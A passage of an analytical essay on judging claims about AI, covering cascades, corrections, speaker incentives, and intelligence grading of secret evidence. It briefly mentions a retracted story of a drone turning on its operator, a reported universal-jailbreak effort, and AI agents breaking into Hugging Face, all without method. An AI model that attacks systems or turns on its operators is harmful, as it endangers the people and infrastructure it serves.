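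AI researchers replied within hours. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Murphy, "Every sentence is incorrect." She explained afterwards in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that nothing inside the chatbot decides anything, and that its training data included plenty about chemistry. Murphy answered that he was "using shorthand" and that his critics wanted to bully policymakers out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics favoured the transparency rules he was pushing for. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told VentureBeat that Murphy was sincere but had fallen for an organised campaign of fear, though he could not say who was organising it.

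The experts were right to object to "decided". But "Every sentence is incorrect" goes too far, because nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn complicated chemistry. It learned what it knew from a huge and very general body of text. The replies also mostly left out the underlying claim that a general chatbot could beat specialised systems at some chemistry. The corrections grew cruder as they spread. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, and Vice quoted a note that users had attached to Murphy's post, which called ChatGPT "a system of averages". Someone who read only those descriptions would have concluded that it could hardly be any good at chemistry, which doesn't follow from how it was trained.

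### Informational cascades

Sensible people can copy one another into an error even if each has some evidence of their own, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Murphy and the people who shared the drone story therefore need not have been foolish to go along with what they heard.

In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to accept something, and accepting it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability $p$, and sees what the earlier people chose but not their evidence. The first person follows their own evidence. The second person does the same if their evidence agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

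With $p = 0.7$, the first two people's evidence can fall out in three ways.

| Evidence of the first two people | Chance | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | Both choose correctly |
| Both wrong | 9% | Both choose wrongly |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | They disagree half the time; otherwise they agree, and are as likely to be wrong as right |

The third person often sees that the first two agree. If both accepted the claim and the third person's own evidence is against it, the first acceptance cancels out that evidence. The second is still a reason to accept, though a weak one because it might have been a coin toss. The claim is then about 57% likely to be true, so the third person should accept it and ignore their own evidence. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice and face the same calculation. The same is true for everyone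 after them, and this pattern is called an informational cascade.

The first two people start a wrong cascade 9% of the time because both had bad evidence, and another 10.5% because of an unlucky coin toss, 19.5% in all. If they disagree, the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the queue eventually settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{(2-p)(1-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.39}{1.58} \approx 24.7\%.$$

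If one person relying on their own evidence is right 70% of the time, a crowd formed this way is right about 75% of the time, whatever its size. Three people who decided separately and took a majority vote would do better, at 78%.

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than what each person has privately, can be enough to lead people to rely on their own evidence again. A better-informed person who arrives late can have the same effect, which is roughly what Mitchell and the other researchers did in the Murphy case. If people can see the earlier evidence instead of only the choices, enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse a mistake. This is a reason for journalists to report how a source knows something.

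The model assumes that everyone in the queue has some evidence of their own, but most of the people who shared the drone story had none. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) also stress that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it completely.

### Availability cascades

Unlike the copiers in that model, people in real arguments care what others think of them, and a claim keeps gaining influence over them as it is repeated. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Each repetition of a vivid story makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable. Meanwhile, people who want approval start to endorse what seems to be the accepted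 view, or at least stop questioning it in public. An availability cascade combines both effects, so it includes an informational cascade and a reputational one, in which people say things they may privately doubt.

Good evidence should end a purely informational cascade, since evidence is all that people were missing. It may do much less against a story that people remember vividly and would risk their standing by doubting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, thought something like this had happened with the drone story. He told DefenseScoop that for people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, the retraction "didn't matter", because the story could have been true. Scharre thought the story would have interested only a few specialists a year earlier, before public worry about AI had grown.

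Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades availability entrepreneurs. The label fits Harris and Raskin, who said they wanted to give their audience a more "visceral" sense of AI's progress. It isn't necessarily an insult, since these campaigns can be selfless and some draw attention to real problems that the public has ignored for years. Social pressure can also discourage people from raising concerns. Murphy felt that experts were shaming him for using the wrong vocabulary, and a politician who watched that exchange might well decide to keep quiet about a real risk.

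### Whether corrections work

Vice changed its drone headline to say that the official "misspoke", but Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) found that a screenshot of the old headline was still circulating on Instagram. Shanahan thought "the damage was done" even though the corrections came quickly.

Experiments are more encouraging, at least for people who see the correction. Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants in *Debunking* (2017). Corrections had a large effect, shifting beliefs by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations compared with leaving the false report uncorrected. But corrected participants still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from people who had never heard the false report.

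Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, found a much smaller lingering effect across 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The correlation was about 0.05, equivalent to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The two estimates differ too much for either to be a reliable measure of the effect for a real news story. They also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error, and worse when that source was credible or people had heard the error several times, all three of which were true of the drone story.

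### Whom AI coverage quotes

Coverage of AI is prone to shared sources partly because so much of it begins with a company announcement. Several articles about one product launch can easily rest on the same source. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. The study predates ChatGPT by four years, so the proportions may be different now, and it did not test whether the articles were accurate.

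### When repetition is worth something

However, some outlets check a story before they repeat it. If a false story has an even chance of failing each outlet's checks, and the checks are independent, it gets past three outlets only one time in eight. A story that three careful newsrooms each investigated before running therefore deserves more belief than one that a single newsroom ran and two others copied.

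Reports can be "truly separate" on one question and still rely on the same source for another. Fox News and Full Fact each did some checking on the drone story, and together they established beyond reasonable doubt that the Air Force denied it. But they both relied on the same press officer's word that the denial was true. Similarly, a dozen reporters who each watched a recording of Warner's hearing could confirm what he said there, but they would have learned nothing about the test.

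## What companies and their critics stand to gain from a claim

The drone story, if true, would have embarrassed the Air Force, which employed the press officer who denied it. That gave readers some reason to discount her denial, but no new reason to believe that a drone had turned on its operator. Most people who make claims about AI have a similar stake, whether in money, votes, budgets or a reputation for having been right.

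In June 2026 Alper, Barany and colleagues, a group made up largely of mathematicians, warned governments in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. They advised policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. Mathematicians also have something to lose, and much of the Declaration concerns the threat that AI poses to their hiring, funding and independence. Four months later OpenAI released its solutions to 372 open problems. Although the company had a commercial incentive to exaggerate, its AI had solved the problems.

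### Who gains from which claim

A developer can gain from claims that its model is powerful, dangerous or safe. A powerful model attracts customers, investors and recruits. A warning that a model is dangerous can attract them too, since a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one. Such a warning can also strengthen the case for strict rules that a large company could afford to follow but a small one could not. A company that sounds safe can sell more easily to banks and hospitals, and may avoid regulation or a lawsuit. Developers have the most reason to overstate a model's abilities when they launch it, and to understate them when a legal threshold or an export ban depends on them.

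Other speakers have mixed interests too.

| Speaker | Possible gain from overstating | Possible gain from understating |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | A case for restricting the competitor | Customers who see no reason to switch |
| Investor | Higher valuations | Fewer rules for the companies it owns |
| Agency head | A larger budget | Adversaries who don't know what the agency can do |
| Lawmaker | Support for a bill | A reason to leave an industry alone |
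| Campaigner or academic critic | Urgency and donations | A name for seeing through hype |

The people involved in the Mythos story had different interests. If Rudd did tell Warner that a test had got into almost all of the classified systems, he was admitting a weakness in networks that his agency helps to protect. That counts in favour of the account, although he might also have wanted money to repair the networks. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing, and the most alarming version best supported his argument. The anonymous official who told AP that finding flaws is different from exploiting them worked for a government that benefited from a milder version, because it would rather not advertise its weaknesses.

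People who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to start an AI company or buy shares in one, and people who expect it to be dangerous are more likely to campaign against it. The belief often comes before the interest, so having an interest in a claim does not mean that someone is insincere.

### How much an interest should count

Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence neither supports nor undermines the claim. The model Heron 2 and the figures below are invented.

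| Statement | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance of hearing it if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's maker says Heron 2 hacks better than any rival | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| An outside tester with nothing at stake says the same | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Heron's maker says Heron 2's safeguards failed | 30% | 1% | 30 |

A company's boast about its model is weak evidence because the company would probably make it whether or not it were true. It is still evidence for the claim. If the company were equally likely to boast in both cases, the claim would be as probable as before. The boast would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to boast about a weak model than about a strong one, which is rarely plausible.

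The 60% in the first row would be much lower if outsiders could quickly expose a false boast. OpenAI published a machine-checkable proof with its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so outsiders might have exposed a false announcement in about a day. A speaker's interest therefore matters most when outsiders cannot check the claim, such as the result of a classified test.

The last row describes a statement against interest. The maker seldom admits to a failure, but would almost never invent one. American courts use similar reasoning when they accept some hearsay from unavailable witnesses because the statement could have put their money or liberty at risk. One example is Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

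It can be hard to tell whether a claim serves the interests of whoever makes it. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release seems to be speaking against its own interest, since companies don't usually advertise their products as hazards. But if the apparent danger attracts customers, the claim is promotional.

### Whether danger warnings are marketing

People suspected that AI companies' claims about their models were marketing even before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. It released only a small version and withheld the full one, which it said could be used "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside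 a model, for the small version and 1,558 million for the full one. OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. The full model came out in November, CSET reported.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Howard agreed that it involved no real leap in algorithms. CSET found that people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision to withhold the model, and MIT Technology Review recorded the same split between "smart precaution" and "publicity stunt".

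Seven years later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same accusation against a competitor, Anthropic. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the restricted release of Mythos Preview was "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. OpenAI had launched its own cybersecurity model that month (Nolan, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, 2026), so Altman stood to gain if customers saw Anthropic's caution as marketing.

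KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory behind the accusation in more detail. OpenAI knew that journalists would write more about research that looked dangerous. It therefore withheld the model to get sensational stories, which made the company better known and its safety work seem more valuable. A general version of the argument, which covers Mythos too, runs as follows:

1. A danger warning brings publicity.
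2. The publicity is worth more than the delay costs.
3. The developer therefore gave the warning for the sake of publicity.
4. The warning can therefore be ignored.

Good evidence supports the claim about publicity. CSET judged that the decision to withhold GPT-2 drew more attention than the quality of the model's writing did. KDnuggets pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, which shows that it wanted coverage, but nearly every laboratory that announces a result wants coverage too.

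OpenAI quite possibly gained more from the publicity around withholding GPT-2 than it lost from the delay, though this tradeoff varies by case. It was not selling the model, so withholding it cost no obvious revenue. It mainly lost goodwill among researchers, who complained that they could not easily reproduce or verify the work.

Anthropic did have a product to sell, but nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5. If general sales would have brought in $50 million a week, an invented figure, the company gave up $450 million. The true loss could be much smaller, because some customers would have waited, and a company short of computing power could have used the same chips to sell its other models. The delay also gave competitors time to catch up. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the publicity from the restriction was worth more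 than the lost sales.

Even if a claim benefits a company, that does not show the company made it for publicity. The company's conduct is better evidence of its motive. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, arranged for four research organisations to study the model, and spoke to more than five groups that had replicated it. Two other language-model teams, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, adopted similar staged releases. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would defy OpenAI by publishing his own copy, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. These people had less to gain from OpenAI's publicity than OpenAI did, and at least some of them found its concern about release reasonable.

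Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. The company "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release", according to a photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). To a sceptic, a general release nine weeks later suggests that the claim of danger lasted only as long as the publicity. Anthropic can reply that the public version has classifiers that divert risky requests. It also still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September, when the restriction was no longer news. But exclusive access can itself be a selling point, so this conduct is consistent with caution, commercial motives or both.

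A motive to exaggerate does not prove that a danger is invented, because a developer with a truly dangerous model would also hold it back and say why. Judging the danger takes evidence about the model. For GPT-2, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better samples, as a propagandist would, and the researchers were partners of OpenAI, which reported the result. The finding supports OpenAI's statement that the text could deceive people, but it does not show that GPT-2 would do much harm. CSET's author approved of the precaution but allowed that GPT-2 may not have been especially risky. The warning fits later models much better, now that machine-written spam and fake articles are common.

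The warning about Mythos Preview has held up better, given outside tests and the AP official's statement that Mythos found flaws in sensitive government systems within hours. Even so, suspicion of hype returned in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A problem that recent advances had not resolved

Claims from people with a stake in a technology can also make it sound safer or better understood than it is. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models. It took evidence from July to September and aimed to encourage innovation while managing risks, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, sent a submission.

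People often call AI models black boxes because researchers can read every number inside one without knowing why it gives a particular answer. Andreessen Horowitz told the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It used the same wording in a letter to President Biden. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes the passage and describes what followed.

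The claim countered an objection to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify and which the firm wanted. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* praised these models for freeing academic researchers from commercial restrictions. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so if nobody can tell what is going on inside it, there is reason for caution before release. That reason would be much weaker if researchers had solved the problem.

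They had not solved it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research into the inner workings of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Both Nanda and the website had an interest in rebutting it, because his employer competes with open-source developers and the website belongs to campaigners whose case against building more powerful AI depends partly on nobody understanding it. But two people who had backed the claim also conceded that it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and admitted under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but did not much care about the subject.

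These statements go against the speakers' own interests, which makes them stronger evidence than Nanda's objection. Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also acknowledged how little the field understands its models, an awkward admission for people who sell them. The campaigners know of no attempt by the firm or its co-signatories to correct what they told the two governments. Carmack's explanation also shows that many eminent people may sign a text only because they trust whoever wrote it.

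### Human reasoning "next year"

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used a claim about AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said officials had allocated 90% of the current budget in advance, when they could not know what they would need to pay for. As an example, she said that when they negotiated that budget, they thought AI "would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

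Three months earlier, von der Leyen had been more careful. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May she had replaced "some" with "we", presenting the forecast as the Commission's own.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited professional knowledge in its own services and a review of the scientific literature, and it named four people. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia all run companies that gain from high expectations of AI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal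 who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

These may not have been the speechwriter's sources. The Council said in a complaint, covered in RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, that at least one link in the answer had come from ChatGPT. Someone may have used the chatbot only to find a link to an article they already knew, but officials may also have looked for supporting sources after the request arrived.

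MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that the scientists made their request to von der Leyen on 10 November. The number of signatories later passed 200. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces much of their letter, which calls the statement "unscientific and inaccurate". The letter describes the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and says that repeating them without independent verification damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge.

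The scientists were right that the head of a government institution should not turn three executives' forecasts into an official expectation without checking them. But that passage of the letter named the executives and left out Bengio, whom the Commission could best have cited against the charge that it had relied on marketing. It also contrasted the forecasts with "empirical evidence and formal proof", though no forecast of technical progress comes with a formal proof. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) went further than the letter and described von der Leyen's remark as a claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans, when she had spoken only of approaching human reasoning.

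According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission replied that it was "not predicting human-level AI next year" but saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than "human-level AI", but "we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction, and the Commission avoided defending it.

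By the end of 2026, the year in question, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and solved hundreds of other open mathematical problems. In mathematical reasoning, at least, the executives' forecast was much closer than 2050, whatever their motives. The Leiden Declaration warns against using particular mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning, and von der Leyen never said what kind of reasoning she meant. But calling the claim "inaccurate" was also a confident judgement about the future, and later events have counted against it.

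It is less clear that the statement changed any policy. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, found similar language in the Commission's plan for AI, which expects the next models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence. They linked such speculation to public spending, including about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI project, and to the EU's aim of tripling data-centre capacity. Shrishak works for the Council that obtained the documents. The article shows that Commission planners shared the expectation, but not that they would have spent less without it. Von der Leyen also justified a flexible budget by citing floods, heatwaves and other emergencies, so she could have made her case without the sentence about AI.

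### What senators heard

Single cases like these cannot show how often claims by interested parties influence lawmakers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) identified recurring themes in 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it to protect American values. Senators then adopted these three ideas.

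Leach also found that senators often dropped the industry's own qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer. Altman was more careful than Blumenthal, even though he had a product to sell. But the pattern is less consistent than Leach suggests, since another of the examples, from Senator Dick Durbin, keeps the words "potential" and "could".

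Some of the large claims came from witnesses outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, put the cash value of AI with general human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach gives the industry's share of witnesses as ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them simply as tech industry. Several others have mixed labels, including Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry. The paper illustrates its themes with chosen quotations and doesn't count how often each theme occurred. It also can't show that senators got these ideas from the witnesses rather than from the news.

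The paper starts from its own assumption that AI models copy their training material and do not learn or understand. If that were right, most claims about what AI might discover would be hype by definition. But the assumption is hard to reconcile with a model that found an algorithm nobody had published.

### What commenters cite

US agencies planning a rule on AI usually invite written comments from the public. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence in these comments. They expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as an earlier study had found in the food industry.

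The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and other material with little to analyse, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the citations, and the team checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

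Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited considerably more legal and government sources than their members did.

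About 56% of the 779 commenters in that analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and, contrary to expectation, businesses did so about as often as everyone else. More than half of all self-citations (55%) came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An agency that discounted only companies' self-citations would miss 28 of these 38.

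The number of citations in a comment is a poor guide to its accuracy. Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for, and they could not measure any effect on the final rules. They also classed most company material as websites, the category businesses cited most, without knowing what those pages contained. For a frontier developer, that category could include a press release or a model card with the only published results for a restricted model.

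## Claims that rest on secret evidence

A claim that rests on a classified test or an unnamed official usually leaves readers with nothing to look up, unlike a citation in a public comment. They also cannot find out which tools, access or human help produced the result.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. When a politician misdescribes a classified test, the people who know better have promised not to discuss it. They may feel able to say the account is wrong, but a useful correction would name the systems and explain how the testers got in, which are details they have to protect. This may be why the officials who disputed Warner's account of the NSA's test spoke anonymously and said so little.

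Agencies mostly decline to comment, and readers can learn nothing from the refusal, though they sometimes take it as a hint that a story is true. An agency that denied false stories and stayed silent about true ones would confirm the true ones by its silence, so it has to refuse in both cases to keep any secrets. Readers also learn little when an official won't explain how the government knows something, because the official may be protecting a well-placed informant or may not want to admit that the claim rests only on a rumour.

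### How intelligence services grade reports

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because they rarely meet the informants whose reports they read. Many services use the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

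| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mostly on the source's record, and the number on whether the content makes sense and fits other information. A story that contradicts everything else is a B5 if it comes from an informant who is usually right, while a habitual liar's story is an E1 if several independent sources confirm it. F and 6, though last on their scales, mean only that the officer has no basis for judging, as with a source who has never reported before.

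In practice officers find it hard to grade a source's reliability separately from a report's credibility. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people mostly assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, perhaps because they let the source's reputation decide how believable the report was. People who read the codes also struggle to interpret them consistently. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to compare pairs of graded reports, and separately to put a probability on each grade. In a third of cases the captains' probabilities contradicted their comparisons or failed to support them.

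The Admiralty system grades single reports. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), for assessments that analysts build from many reports. The directive requires analysts to express probability with one of two sets of terms, which it ties to numbers.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
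| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the source material. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate of even odds that a foreign laboratory has a certain chip. Because readers confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. It does not define "high confidence", so two agencies could use the phrase differently.

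The directive also tells analysts to keep evidence apart from their assumptions and judgements. For example, "An informant said the chips arrived in March" is evidence, while "The company has been using them since spring" is a judgement that assumes the informant was right and the company installed the chips. These rules are partly a response to the failure of the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, which used confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required agencies to check how well their analysts expressed uncertainty. The directive applies only to analysts' products, not to what officials tell reporters.

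### What a paraphrase leaves out

In an invented example, an informant with a grade of C says that a foreign laboratory trained a model on smuggled chips, and the officer grades the content 3. An analyst adds shipping records and writes that the laboratory "likely" used the chips, then explains in the next sentence that he has low confidence in this because most of the evidence comes from one person. An official who has read the assessment tells a reporter, "We believe they used smuggled chips," and the story runs under the headline "US says lab used smuggled chips".

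The headline leaves out the C, the 3, the 55–80% and the low confidence. It could have been the same if the report had been an A1 and the analyst nearly certain. Readers therefore can't tell a strong assessment from a weak one, and may overrate a weak one or underrate a strong one.

Intelligence agencies also leave these details out of their public statements. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 its cybersecurity chiefs jointly warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

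The statement doesn't identify who anticipates this, which expectations they mean, or what exactly will happen within months. It cites no evidence and gives no probability. It doesn't mention Mythos or any test, so it doesn't confirm Warner's story, which had spread widely over the previous weekend. The NSA's cybersecurity director was among its signers and may have known about the test, but readers can't tell whether the test influenced the wording.

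The missing evidence matters less here than it might, because the agencies' advice would benefit organisations that followed it even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. The agencies asked executives to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach, and they acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The warning would be much weaker support for a costly measure, such as keeping a model off the market.

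Some retellings made the forecast more definite. *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026), a post on the blog Prophecy Update, said advanced models might be able to "breach and overwhelm" the defences of governments and businesses worldwide within months. The agencies had written that breaches would occur, but not that AI would overwhelm everyone's defences. The post also attributed the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council instead of the agency heads who signed it.

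### Whether to believe officials who have seen the evidence

Officials with access to secret evidence know things that the public does not, so it seems sensible to defer to them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The officials saw the evidence.
2. They could interpret it.
3. They report it accurately.
4. Nobody selected what to release in order to persuade the public.

Two older cases make good tests because much of the secret material has since become public. One is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed Senator Stuart Symington, who then wrote a top-secret letter to the president (*Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*). The CIA had counted six Soviet test launches and expected the Soviet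 Union to have 500 working missiles by about 1961. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and at most 130 by 1962. Symington thought the CIA's figures were too low. According to Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Kennedy received intelligence estimates in 1961 that the gap was a myth.

The other case is Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, used his story at the United Nations in February 2003 to argue that Iraq was a threat, and the United States invaded the following month. The plants did not exist. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) compiles the public record of what officials knew.

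The CIA had seen very little of Curveball's evidence at first hand because German intelligence would not let the agency meet him or read the original transcripts. The Germans translated his English and Arabic statements into German, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then had them translated back into English. The DIA circulated "almost 100 reports" from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, so an analyst could easily have felt well informed. Only one American official met him before the war, and that official worried that he was an alcoholic and was not sure he was who he claimed to be. The public heard from Powell and had no way of knowing how far he was from the informant. This weakens the argument that, because the people closest to Curveball were the ones with doubts, the public should simply defer to whoever is closest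 to a source.

The missile gap is a better test of whether officials can interpret what they see. The CIA had counted six Soviet test launches, though Symington's own informants put the number much higher, and the forecast was 500 missiles. Symington thought six tests were too few for that forecast, since the American programme would need about 100 test flights before it had 64 working missiles. He took this as a sign that the CIA had missed most of the Soviet tests, but he could also have concluded that the forecast was far too high. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", which is a fair defence. Outsiders had nothing better to go on, and the government itself corrected the error once it had aerial and satellite photographs. But an outsider who wanted to defer to officials in 1958 would first have had to choose between Dulles and Symington,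 who had both seen secret evidence and disagreed about it.

Symington reported the CIA's figures carefully and kept them separate from his informants' figures. Powell did worse, although he and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters checking each item in his speech. He then told the Security Council that other sources had "corroborated" the eyewitness account. But Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, later wrote that colleagues had told him in January that the analysts had nothing except Curveball.

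The warnings had not got through to senior officials. The head of German intelligence wrote to George Tenet, the CIA's director, in December 2002, and repeated that Americans could not meet the source. Tenet says he never saw the letter and heard only that the Germans had cleared the material. Drumheller says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, while Tenet remembers a call about a phone number. Officials do have reasons to be accurate, since colleagues can object and later inquiries can expose them. When the CIA and DIA announced in May 2003 that the mobile laboratories had been found in Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly objected within days. But the war had already begun, and the main inquiries did not report until 2004 and 2005.

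Evidence can also become selective without anyone ordering it. The presidential commission that investigated the failure found that analysts resisted information against Curveball because he supported what they already assumed, according to extracts in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). They had also used his claims in the October 2002 estimate, so they had something to lose if he was lying. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted the commission's account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" when they questioned him. At least one of them raised doubts after the invasion, too late to affect Powell's speech, but other analysts would have noticed what happened. The commission's chapter on Iraq found no evidence that politicians had distorted the intelligence.

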